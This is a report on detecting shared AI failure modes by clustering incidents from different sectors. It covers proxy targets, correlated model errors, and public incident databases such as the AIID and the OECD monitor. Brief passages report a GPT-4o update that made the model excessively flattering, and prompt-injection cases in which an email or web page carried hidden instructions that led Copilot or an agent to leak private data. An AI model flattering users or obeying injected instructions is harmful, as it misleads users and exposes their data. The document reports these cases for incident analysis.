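# Detecting systemic AI failure modes by clustering incidents across unrelated sectors

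## AI incidents and the case for comparing them across sectors

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system contributes to harming someone or, under some definitions, comes close to doing so. Several public databases collect reports of these incidents, but most investigations take place within a single sector. Health researchers and regulators examine hospital systems, financial authorities examine lending systems, and neither group has much reason to read the other's reports. This division works well if the two kinds of system fail for different reasons, but if they often fail for the same reason, someone should be comparing them. One proposal is to pool the reports from every sector and have a computer group similar ones.

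American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted patients' costs rather than how ill they were, and Black patients, who had less access to care, cost about $1,800 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

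The second case comes from student lending. Until September 2017, the lender Earnest scored refinancing applicants partly on the average loan default rate at their college, according to its settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (*Assurance of Discontinuance*). The office alleges that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. It announced the $2.5 million settlement, which also covers other practices, in July 2025 (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*). Earnest denies the allegations.

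In the third, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used an AI tool to pick out recruits with police experience, who could take a short online course instead of eight weeks of in-person training. The tool flagged anyone with the word "officer" in their résumé, including compliance officers and people who wrote that they hoped to become ICE officers, according to Gizmodo's *AI tool reportedly sent ICE recruits into the field without proper training*. The evidence is thinner here because both Gizmodo and The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* relay an NBC News story that rests on two unnamed officials.

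In all three cases, the system scored something easy to measure instead of what mattered: cost instead of illness, a college's record instead of an applicant's reliability, and a word on a résumé instead of a career. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* calls the hospital case "proxy failure", and the term seems to fit the other two. But it may be loose enough to cover failures with different causes. A college's default rate may carry some information about whether its graduates will repay, while the résumé tool looks more like careless text matching.

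### Incidents, reports, near misses and hazards

A report is one account of an event, such as a news article, a court filing or a regulator's notice, and a single incident may have many reports. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020), which introduced the AI Incident Database (AIID), gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, which have 18 reports under one incident number. Counting reports instead of incidents measures press attention as much as failure.

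An event can count as an AI incident even if the AI system was not the main cause of the harm. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. If so, editors exclude the event. For example, if a company collects data for an AI program and exposes it through ordinary faulty access controls, this is a data breach and does not count as an AI incident.

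People disagree most about whether to count events that caused no harm as incidents. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reserves "incident" for actual harm. It classes near misses as hazards, which are any events or circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident. The AIID counts near misses, which it calls "near harm", as incidents, and keeps a separate category, "issues", for dangers that have not yet produced an event.

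The EU's AI Act defines only "serious incidents", which are those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) interpret this definition as excluding near misses.

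An example from the AIID's guide shows how much depends on this. A fraudster uses a cloned voice to persuade someone to transfer money, but a bank employee steps in before it is sent. The first row of the table classifies that event, and the other two classify slightly different versions of it.

| What happens | AIID | OECD | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank employee stops the transfer | Incident (near harm) | Hazard | Not a serious incident |
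| The transfer goes through and the victim loses the money | Incident | Incident, since financial loss counts as harm to property | Serious incident only if the harm to property is serious |
| Researchers show that the tool could support such a fraud, but nobody has tried it | Issue | Hazard | Not a serious incident |

Even the case in the middle row might never be reported to a European regulator. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) limits the reporting duty in Article 73 of the Act to high-risk systems, with a separate duty for the most powerful general-purpose models. But all three cases involve the same technique, so a researcher trying to understand it would want to see them all.

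The AIID's own boundary for near harm causes a similar difficulty because it can separate events caused by the same fault. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, the guide counts the event as near harm. It usually does not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard worked.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study of reporting in nine safety-critical settings, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. It uses a working definition that includes both harm and near misses. This wider definition seems better for studying causes, since a near miss can reveal a fault as well as an injury can.

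### Harm, setting and mechanism

Analysts can sort AI incidents by harm (a patient goes without care, an applicant pays a higher rate), by setting (a hospital, a lender), or by failure mechanism, the causal chain that led the system to the bad result. Detecting failure modes across sectors depends on sorting by mechanism. Sorting by harm or setting hinders this because it can separate incidents that share a mechanism.

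The Earnest settlement shows why harm is a poor guide to cause. The Attorney General's Office objects both to the model's use of college default rates and to how the company's staff used its scores. Until 2018, underwriters could override the model at their discretion, with no written policy on exceptions, and some applicants in similar financial circumstances got different outcomes. The lender is therefore accused of treating applicants unfairly in two ways that have different causes, and dropping the college variable would not fix the problem with overrides.

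Incidents in the same setting can also involve different failures. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of accidents involving the same models of automated vehicle, in which one car brakes unexpectedly on a highway and another misidentifies a stop sign.

The remedy for an AI failure depends on its mechanism. Obermeyer and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the suspected cause. They trained new models on the same kind of data, one to predict cost and another to predict flare-ups of chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the first model and 26.7% under the second. This is close to the strongest evidence a study can give for a mechanism, and it required access to the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective.

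Very few incidents come with that kind of access. A news story usually describes the harm and the setting, but the reporter may not know the mechanism, and Paeth and colleagues warn that sometimes nobody can recover it. Developers do not always have the relevant facts either, because customers modify systems and logs go missing.

Existing records link some similar events. The AIID calls a repeat of an incident a "variant", but a variant must involve the same system as the original and have similar causes and harms. The hospital algorithm and the lender's scorecard are different systems, so they could not qualify. Editors could mark them as "related", a looser label that can reflect a common actor, campaign, lawsuit or mechanism. Atherton and McGregor caution that this label does not prove a common cause.

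### What clustering does

Clustering means grouping records by similarity without fixing the categories beforehand. A librarian who shelves books under existing subject headings is classifying them, whereas one who puts similar books in piles and then works out what each pile has in common is clustering them. The piles depend on whether the librarian judges similarity by colour, size or subject, and any of these would be a valid choice.

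The OECD already uses clustering to group news reports into incidents and to sort coverage by theme, but not to find mechanisms. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor takes data from a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and clusters those that describe the same event. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* then organises the coverage into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health.

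Those themes help in tracking what the press worries about, but they mix harms with settings. A program that compares the wording of reports will tend to do the same. Accounts of the hospital algorithm mention patients and illness, while accounts of the Earnest case mention loans and colleges, so the program is likely to produce a health group and a finance group, which repeats the division between sectors. To group proxy failures together, someone has to make the program focus on the causal part of each account, if there is one. Even then, the result is only a candidate group, a set of incidents that may share a mechanism, until someone tests it.

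### What sector review might miss

Under sector review, the bodies responsible for one sector collect and analyze its failures. They could miss a wider pattern partly because each sector has too few cases to reveal it. If the same mechanism caused two failures in each of five sectors, each regulator would see two cases that look like bad luck, even though all ten together might prompt an inquiry.

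Differences in vocabulary also make similar incidents hard to find across sectors. The Massachusetts settlement uses "disparate impact" and "weighted inputs", terms from fair-lending law and credit scoring. Obermeyer and colleagues write about the choice of "label", a machine-learning term for the quantity a model learns to predict. Press accounts of the ICE tool refer to an AI error. A financial examiner who searched for more cases like Earnest's using the language of the Earnest file would find neither of the others.

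Access to evidence is another problem. Sidhu and colleagues observe that the signs of an incident may be scattered among cloud providers, model developers and the companies that build on those models, so no single actor sees them all. They also find no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries track them routinely.

This shows that sector review could miss shared mechanisms, not that it does. Sector review can also examine an incident in much more depth than a news report. The Attorney General's Office could establish which variable went into Earnest's scorecard and the day it was removed, details a newspaper article rarely has. A single case can also yield a general lesson. Obermeyer and colleagues studied one algorithm in one sector and still suggested that convenient proxies could be a source of bias in many contexts. Pooling thousands of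 shallow reports therefore has to offer something more, such as evidence of how widespread a problem is, or mechanisms that no investigator thought of.

### Precedents in aviation and software security

McGregor took aviation as one model for the AIID. Aviation investigators distinguish an accident, which involves substantial damage or loss of life, from an incident, which raises the risk of one. A cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but one that burns them is an accident. The aviation sense of "incident" is closer to the OECD's "hazard" than to its "incident". Experts investigate both accidents and incidents, and their findings go into a shared database covering human as well as technical factors. McGregor partly credits this practice for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. It is hard to say how much the practice contributed, since aircraft and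 training improved over the same decades.

Aviation is a limited precedent for comparing sectors, though, because it is a single sector. Aircraft operate in a well-defined context, as McGregor acknowledges, while AI systems can be used anywhere.

Software security comes closer. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly disclosed flaw its own identifier, which people in any industry can use, and by 2020 it held 141,076 entries. A companion list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), covers the more general weaknesses behind such flaws. MITRE, the organisation behind both lists, describes a vulnerability as a specific instance in a specific product and a weakness as an underlying condition that can lead to vulnerabilities in many products. For example, copying input into memory without checking that it fits is a weakness, and each program in which an attacker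 can exploit that mistake has a vulnerability.

Grouping AI incidents by mechanism would turn a list of individual incidents into a list of failure types. The AIID borrowed its numbered identifiers from CVE and left outside groups to add their own classifications. But a CVE entry describes a flaw that someone has found in a product, whereas an AI incident record describes an event, and the flaw behind it may never be found. Anyone clustering AI incidents therefore has to infer many of the flaws before generalising from them as security analysts do.

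### Three claims to keep apart

The case for clustering incidents across sectors combines three claims:

1. Shared mechanisms exist. Systems in different sectors fail through the same causal chain often enough to matter.
2. Clustering can find them. Grouping incident reports brings together cases with a common mechanism, and not just cases with a common topic or a common style of reporting.
3. Clustering finds them sooner. It raises a warning before the bodies responsible for each sector would have done so on their own.

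Each claim needs its own evidence. If someone already has proxy failure in mind and looks for it in hospitals, lending and recruitment, any match gives some support to the first claim but not the second, because a person made the match. The second claim could also be true without the third, since a program might perfectly recover a mechanism from old reports when specialists had already understood that mechanism for years.

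Regulators also want early warning. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists detecting risks early among the aims of the AI Act's reporting duty. The third claim should therefore be tested by comparing clustering with sector bodies that are also trying to be quick, and clustering is at a disadvantage because it must wait for reports to appear. Earnest stopped using the college default rate in September 2017, and the hospital study came out in October 2019. If the July 2025 settlement was the first public account of the scorecard, no database of public reports could have linked the two cases until nearly six years after the hospital study.

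## What makes a failure shared across sectors

A hospital and a lender have different staff, data and regulators, so if their AI systems fail in the same way, something must connect the failures. The systems may share a component, such as a model or a dataset. Their developers may have independently made the same design choice, or staff at the two organizations may have fallen into the same working practice. A failure mechanism that recurs for any of these reasons is a systemic failure mode.

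### Shared components

A common-cause failure occurs when a single event disables several parts of a system. A factory may install a second pump in case the first breaks down, but if both run on the same power supply, a power cut stops them both. Engineers often estimate this risk with the beta-factor model. According to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, who study safety systems with built-in backups, the model became the default because the safety standard IEC 61508 includes it.

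The model takes each component's probability of failing, p, and assumes that a fraction β of its failures comes from a cause that hits every component at once. The chance that two components both fail is then roughly:

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers the shared cause, and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide.

Suppose two organisations each use an AI system that fails with probability 0.01. If their failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.01², or 0.0001. If a tenth of each system's failures come from a shared cause, the probability that both fail is 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.0011, which is about 11 times as high. Learning that one system has failed then raises the chance that the other has failed too from 1% to about 11%.

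The figure of a tenth is only for illustration. Estimating β for real AI systems would require knowing why systems failed at many organisations, and public incident records seldom include this. The model also assumes that a shared cause affects every organisation at the same time. A flaw in an AI model may instead go unnoticed at one organisation for months, until a particular input triggers it. That delay makes early warning possible. If every organisation failed on the same day, comparing their reports might explain the failure but could not help anyone avoid it.

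*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes two flaws in products that people use in many sectors. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had combined to cause the problem. A company that had built GPT-4o into its own product could hardly have identified this cause. The other flaw was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Security testers put malicious instructions in an email and got the assistant to reveal sensitive information without the user's knowledge. A law firm and a hospital using the same version would presumably have been equally exposed. Either flaw could have caused incidents in several sectors, but it is unclear whether either did.

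### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Research on algorithmic monoculture, the use of one algorithm for all decisions of a certain kind, gives some reason to think that organisations can share causes of failure even when they buy from different vendors.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, compare monoculture to farmland planted with a single crop, which one disease can destroy. In their model of hiring, monoculture can also cause harm without such a shock. Two firms can each gain by adopting the same, more accurate algorithm and still make worse hires overall, because the second firm to choose gets no independent assessment of the candidates the algorithm misjudged.

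*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) extended the worry to algorithms that differ but share parts. In the paper's experiments, training models on the same data reliably made outcomes more alike, so the same people tended to get bad results from each model. Results were mixed for models built on a common foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks.

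*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test. It used the answers of 349 language models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on Hugging Face's public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another public leaderboard, Helm. Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

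| Leaderboard | Average agreement when both models were wrong | Agreement expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 60% | 33% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement between models by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. Most of the agreement was present even between models that shared neither. More accurate models also made more similar errors, regardless of developer. In one unusual case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. If the two do share a component, their customers had no easy way to find out.

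Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two people who had never met would also tend to pick them. A comparison with people would be more informative. Kim and colleagues cite one by Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble each other much more than people's do.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model for the same job, the figure would be 75%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable and every firm was right to reject them, so the simulation measures agreement better than failure.

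Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, separated the two. They gave ten language models from ten developers a job vacancy and two applicants to choose between, varying the name and graduation date on one application to signal a different race, gender or age. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant, and collected 121,600 choices for each version.

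Post-training made the models better at choosing applicants by their qualifications, but the share of applicants they consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Much of that rise may reflect the models agreeing correctly about who was qualified. However, the rate after post-training ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, and qualifications cannot explain this gap because the applications were otherwise identical. Age was the main reason for the gap. Overall, post-training made the models 3.6% less likely to pick older applicants, and eight of the ten models shifted in that direction.

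Bone and colleagues traced the age bias in Olmo, a family of models whose developer releases intermediate versions, and found that it grew during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers. That stage also improved the model's judgement of qualifications the most, so developers cannot simply skip it. The bias looks more like a side effect of several companies using similar training recipes than the result of a single faulty part. The ten models were all small enough to run on one graphics processor, so the result may not apply to the largest commercial models.

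Some researchers doubt that monoculture does much harm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether it raises the risk that every employer rejects the same person. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the welfare loss in one model of a hiring market and finds no grave risk there. These disputes concern whether correlated decisions leave society worse off, but someone searching for shared failure mechanisms mainly needs to know whether the errors are correlated at all. The hiring studies have a bigger gap for that purpose, because they compare firms within one sector and don't show how often a hospital's model and a bank's model go wrong together.

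### Shared design choices

Developers can also repeat each other's mistakes without sharing any software. The clearest example is the proxy target, a form of proxy failure in which the system learns to predict a misleading stand-in. Training requires a number for each person, and if none exists for what the organisation cares about, developers take one from existing records. Those records also reflect other things, such as who could afford to see a doctor, and the system learns these too. It may still look accurate, because developers check its predictions against the same records.

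The hospital algorithm predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients at the score that triggered automatic enrolment in the extra-care programme had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They considered the algorithm typical of tools that, by industry estimates, cover about 200 million people in the United States each year.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines machine-learning systems from several sectors that predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person. The researchers collected 47 examples from 387 news reports, papers and web pages, and chose eight that were consequential, still in use and well enough documented to assess. They then checked each for seven flaws, including a mismatch between the prediction target and the real goal. The table shows five of the eight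 systems. "Partial" means that the evidence comes from a closely related system or from the researchers' reasoning.

| Sector and system | What the organisation wants to know | What the system predicts | Evidence of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare: Optum's ImpactPro, the hospital algorithm | Medical need | Healthcare costs | Concrete |
| Criminal courts: COMPAS | Whether a defendant is a risk if released before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Concrete |
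| Child welfare: Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Whether a child is being mistreated | Placement in foster care, or repeated referrals, within two years | Concrete |
| Hiring: HireVue | Job performance | A measure that depends on the job, such as sales or client ratings | Partial |
| Lending: Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Partial |

COMPAS is the closest match to the hospital algorithm. Arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes, just as healthcare costs depend on access as well as on illness. Both measures are more distorted for Black people than for White people. The hiring case has the same structure but less evidence. If an employer of tutors trains a system on client ratings, and clients rate some groups unfairly, the system will learn to mark down applicants from those groups. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that students'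 ratings of their instructors are biased, which makes this plausible, but nobody has examined the workings of HireVue's system as Obermeyer and colleagues did with ImpactPro.

Another recurring design choice among the same eight systems is to train on people whom someone has already selected. Upstart knows who defaulted only among those who received a loan. HireVue learns from people the employer has already hired, and the Allegheny tool learns from families who used public services, which leaves out those who could pay for private help. The developers cannot easily check how their systems perform on everyone else.

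Wang and colleagues relied on argument and case studies, not clustering. They worked through the steps of building a predictive system, asked what could go wrong at each, and then looked for evidence in their cases. They expected the same flaws to recur because every developer takes the same steps, and they judged that all seven flaws applied to all eight systems. This supports the claim that shared mechanisms exist but does not show how common they are, since the researchers picked prominent cases and already knew what they were looking for. They found only partial evidence for 34 of the 56 combinations of system and flaw, which they attribute partly to secretive companies and a lack of research. They say that being partial does not make the evidence weak.

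Tax audits provide a more rigorous parallel to the hospital study. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS does not observe race, so the researchers estimated it from names and places of residence.

The researchers then compared ways of choosing whom to audit. A model that predicted only whether someone had underreported their tax tended to select Black taxpayers more often. According to the tax-law blog Procedurally Taxing, a model that predicted how much tax was missing found twice as much underreporting as the status quo while selecting Black taxpayers at a lower rate than others. Evelyn Smith, one of the researchers, explained in an article from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that Black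 taxpayers are more likely to have low incomes, which leaves them less opportunity to underreport large sums. The choice of what to predict was probably not the only cause of the disparity, because much of it arose among people claiming a tax credit for low-income workers.

### Shared working practices

All AI systems make mistakes, and the harm often depends on whether anyone corrects them. Staff may accept outputs they should have checked, as when lawyers file citations that a chatbot invented. Or the people affected may have no way to appeal. In either case an ordinary error goes uncorrected, and it can recur because nobody who knows the facts can stop it.

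Wang and colleagues found that none of the eight systems they studied seemed to offer a satisfactory way to contest decisions. Defendants cannot correct the criminal-history data behind a COMPAS score, although errors in those data have led to wrong scores. Dutch parents whom an algorithm wrongly accused of welfare fraud also had no recourse. A proper appeal requires staff to explain the decision, give the person access to their data and review the case, which takes time that automation was supposed to save. Upstart advertises that it fully automates over 75% of its loan decisions, and the developer of Velogica, a life-insurance system, says that fewer than 5% of applications need a human underwriter. Insurers, lenders and courts all face this trade-off between offering appeals and saving time, so they may well often settle it the same way.

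There is less evidence about deference to algorithms. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that people tend to trust algorithmic predictions over human judgement, but this does not show that staff deferred in a particular case. Earnest's underwriters, for example, overrode their scoring model at their own discretion. An analyst therefore needs some record of what the staff saw and did before attributing a failure to deference.

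Practices also make incidents harder to group because they rarely cause a failure alone. A COMPAS score may be wrong because of a clerical error in a criminal record, and may harm the defendant because they cannot challenge it. That incident belongs both with other data errors and with other cases where people had no way to appeal.

### When two failures count as the same

Two failures can reasonably be treated as the same if a single causal description fits both and a single kind of fix would have prevented both. Both conditions are needed, because similar words can describe problems that need different remedies, and one fix can prevent failures with different causes. A careful human reviewer, for example, might catch both a typing error and a biased score.

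Ezell and colleagues support the emphasis on fixes. Their framework treats an incident as a chain of causes, some in the AI system, some in its surroundings and some in how it handled the task. When a cause fits more than one category, they advise analysts to choose the one that best helps identify a remedy. In their example, an agent reads a web page containing malicious instructions and sends private data to a stranger. Developers could have improved the agent's input filtering or blocked the page. Two incidents can therefore share one cause and differ in another, so it makes sense to apply the test to each cause separately.

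The hospital algorithm and the tax audits count as a shared failure. Both selected people using a target that differed from the real goal, and the difference was correlated with race. The fix for both is to choose a target closer to the goal, and in both cases researchers built the alternative and found that it helped. For the audits, this assumes that the IRS's real goal is to recover unpaid tax rather than to catch as many people as possible who owe something. The harms were very different, with one group receiving too little care and the other too many audits.

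The hospital algorithm, ImpactPro, and Epic's sepsis tool failed for different reasons, although both were commercial products that gave patients risk scores and were widely used in US hospitals. Epic, a large health technology company, released its tool in 2017 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool failed because it predicted poorly. Epic had claimed an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance, but a 2021 study measured 0.63. ImpactPro, in contrast, would have been unfair even if it had predicted costs perfectly. If it turned out that Epic had trained its tool on a poor definition of sepsis, the two cases would be more alike.

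The sepsis tool may have more in common with a system used in courts. The Public Safety Assessment helps judges decide whom to detain before trial, and its developers trained it on 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the training data, so the cut-off for high risk is far too low and courts detain too many people. Epic similarly sold one sepsis model to hospitals everywhere. Testing each product on local data before relying on it might have exposed both problems, though Wang and colleagues classify the two cases under different flaws.

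Applied strictly, the test separates the hospital case, Earnest's scorecard and the ICE résumé tool into three different failures, although the term "proxy failure" seemed to cover them all. In the hospital case, the proxy was the system's prediction target. Earnest's proxy was an input, the default rate at an applicant's college, and the remedy was to drop it. Choosing a new target would have left that input in place. The résumé tool seems to have needed better reading of the text, since it could not tell an aspiring officer from an experienced one.

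### The problem of abstraction

Under a looser standard, they are the same failure, because each organisation relied on a misleading proxy and should have stopped. An even vaguer description, such as "the system did something harmful that better testing would have prevented", would fit any two failures, so finding a shared mechanism in that sense would be trivial.

Wang and colleagues judged that all seven flaws applied to all eight systems. This suits their purpose, because they want developers of every such system to justify it, but labels that fit every case cannot be used to sort incidents, even if they are true.

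Analysts can guard against this by checking which incidents a description excludes. "The system predicted a poor stand-in for the real goal" fits the hospital algorithm but, as far as anyone knows, not the sepsis tool, so it separates two incidents that a reader might otherwise group together. "The system was not tested well enough" would fit almost any incident. The fix should also be specific enough that a developer could have carried it out, such as retraining the model on a different target rather than being more careful.

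A failure can be defensibly described at several levels, and the best one depends on who will use the description. A financial regulator deciding which variables lenders may use needs to keep Earnest's scorecard apart from the hospital algorithm. An official who buys software for many public services might prefer to group them, because asking vendors what each number stands in for could expose both problems. Analysts should choose the level before comparing the incidents, because choosing it afterwards would let them make almost any pair match.

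## Public AI incident databases

Public databases are the easiest place to find AI incidents from several sectors at once. An analyst could start from five:

- the AI Incident Database (AIID)
- the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM)
- the AIAAIC Repository, whose name stands for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies
- the MIT AI Incident Tracker
- the Agent Incident Registry, a newer collection about AI systems that act with some independence, such as coding assistants that can delete files

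These five sources are not independent. All of the MIT tracker's incidents come from the AIID, as do some of the registry's.

The table compares the databases as of late 2026. The size given for AIAAIC is the least certain. It comes from *When AI Fails, What Works* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), which refers to more than 2,000 incidents, and the repository may have grown since.

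| | AIID | AIM | AIAAIC | MIT tracker | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Incident numbers up to 1828 | About 19,470 incidents and hazards | Over 2,000 | Same incidents as the AIID | 487 records |
| Sources | News, court filings, official notices and other public documents | News articles | Public sources | AIID reports | 17 channels, including security advisories, researchers' disclosures, news and incident databases |
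| One entry is | An event or a traceable series of events | A cluster of articles about one event | An incident or controversy | An AIID incident | An event, campaign, advisory or vulnerability |
| What qualifies | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Actual harm, or a plausible risk of it | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | Whatever the AIID accepts | Failures and demonstrated weaknesses of generative AI and physical autonomous systems |
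| Main fields | Date, description, developer, deployer, harmed parties, system | Summary, country, industry, harm type, severity, affected groups | Risk, harm, sector, system, governance | Cause, type of risk, severity of harm | Type of system, autonomy, trigger, causal role, outcome, supporting quotation |
| Editing | Human editors | Language models | Human editors | Language model with spot checks | One curator and one reviewer |
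| Export | Full download | No bulk download described | Public Google Sheet | Interactive charts and record view | Data files accompanying the paper |

### The AI Incident Database

In mid-November 2026, the newest incident on the AI Incident Database's home page was number 1828. The database probably holds slightly fewer incidents than that, because editors retire the numbers of duplicates. Published research often describes a much smaller database. Paeth and colleagues, for example, had just over 750 incidents in 2024.

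The title of McGregor's talk *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026) suggests that the AI Incident Database held about that many reports in May, or roughly four per incident. Some incidents have far more, such as Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which allegedly ranked candidates with a gender bias and has 34 reports under one incident number on the database's *Enterprise AI systems* page. Clustering reports instead of incidents could therefore produce a large "biased hiring" cluster made up mostly of reports about one failure at one company.

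New entries are a poor guide to new failures because editors also add older events. They added 109 incidents between February and April 2026, many of them older. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that he had been searching news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and southeastern Europe for cases missing from the database. Editors added 148 more incidents over the next three months, according to Atherton's following roundup. An analyst who saw a sudden group of similar incidents would need to check whether an editor had searched for them.

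The standard fields record who built the system, who used it and who was harmed, but not why it failed. Optional taxonomies add causes for some incidents. For the rest, an analyst has a description of about 500 characters and the attached reports.

The system tags are more helpful because they let an analyst collect failures of one type of system from law firms, schools and hospitals. Editors tag a system by name and by type, so an incident involving ChatGPT can also appear under "chatbots" and "large language models". However, Atherton and McGregor do not require editors to fill in missing tags when they revise older entries, so searches will tend to favour recent incidents.

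The AIID's inclusion rule also affects what a search finds. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to treat a statistical disparity as an "issue" until someone can tie it to identifiable events. A study showing that lending models reject one group more often might be listed as an issue, while a lawsuit over one lender's decisions appears as an incident. A search for biased scoring should therefore cover both.

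Some overlap within the AIID is deliberate. Editors may create one incident record for a disinformation campaign and a linked one for a particular video within it, and the same report can support both. This helps readers find the video, but an analyst counting failures has to choose whether to count at the level of the campaign or the video.

### The OECD monitor

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) is more than ten times as large as the AIID, mainly because software collects its entries. It listed about 19,470 incidents and hazards at the end of November 2026, up from an OECD count of about 17,048 in mid-September, so it had been growing by roughly 32 entries a day. The OECD's methodology gives the daily average as 10 in one place and 30 in another, and 30 seems to be right.

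One language model filters out irrelevant news events, and a larger one classifies each remaining event as an incident, a hazard or neither. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event gets the majority label. Another model uses three articles from different outlets to write the summary and fill in fields such as industry and type of harm.

This gives AIM broad and rapid coverage, but many entries do not describe single events. Four entries dated 28 and 29 November discuss whether AI might break the encryption that protects banks and private messages. None describes a breach, and two mention the same newly formed group of experts. Other hazards from those two days include an Israeli government forecast of job losses and an Egyptian parliamentary committee's call to ban a video game. AIM labels an entry on AI smart glasses an incident, but the entry describes no single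 failure and combines privacy concerns with bans by airlines, government agencies and other employers.

Removing duplicates automatically would create other errors. On the same two days, AIM listed separate incidents involving two Turkish professors of medicine, one in Trabzon and the other in Samsun, whose likenesses appeared in AI-generated advertisements for fake treatments. Both professors filed criminal complaints, and the two summaries are similarly worded. A program that merged entries based on wording might well combine them.

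A more serious problem for anyone studying causes is that AIM adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate entries. Investigations and court cases usually take longer than four days, so the reports most likely to explain a failure may be separated from the original news, and an analyst would have to link them by hand.

The OECD switched to language models in November 2024 and is still relabelling older entries, so a change in trends around that date could come from the new method.

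### AIAAIC and the MIT tracker

AIAAIC's editors accept controversies as well as incidents, and cover algorithms and automation as well as AI. That breadth could help researchers find shared design choices. A simple formula that a welfare office uses to rank applicants can have the same flaw as a machine-learning model, even if nobody calls it AI.

The AIAAIC repository may be harder to match with other sources. *Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak, 2023) compared the two databases' fields and listed start and end dates for AIID incidents but only a year for AIAAIC incidents. AIAAIC may have changed its format since then. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) identifies differences in structure and detail between incident databases as an obstacle to comparing sectors.

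The MIT tracker uses a language model to classify the AIID's reports under five taxonomies, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). It adds no incidents of its own, so any gap in the AIID will also be in the tracker. Finding the same pattern in both databases therefore does not confirm it.

The labels are useful for describing what the AIID contains. MIT reports that about half the incidents were intentional, that malicious use is the largest category of risk, and that most of that category is fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The AI systems involved were most commonly used to make deepfake videos. A program that clustered the whole AIID would probably find scams first. Someone interested in faulty medical or lending decisions could use MIT's labels to exclude scams, but they would also lose any relevant incident that the model had mislabelled as a scam.

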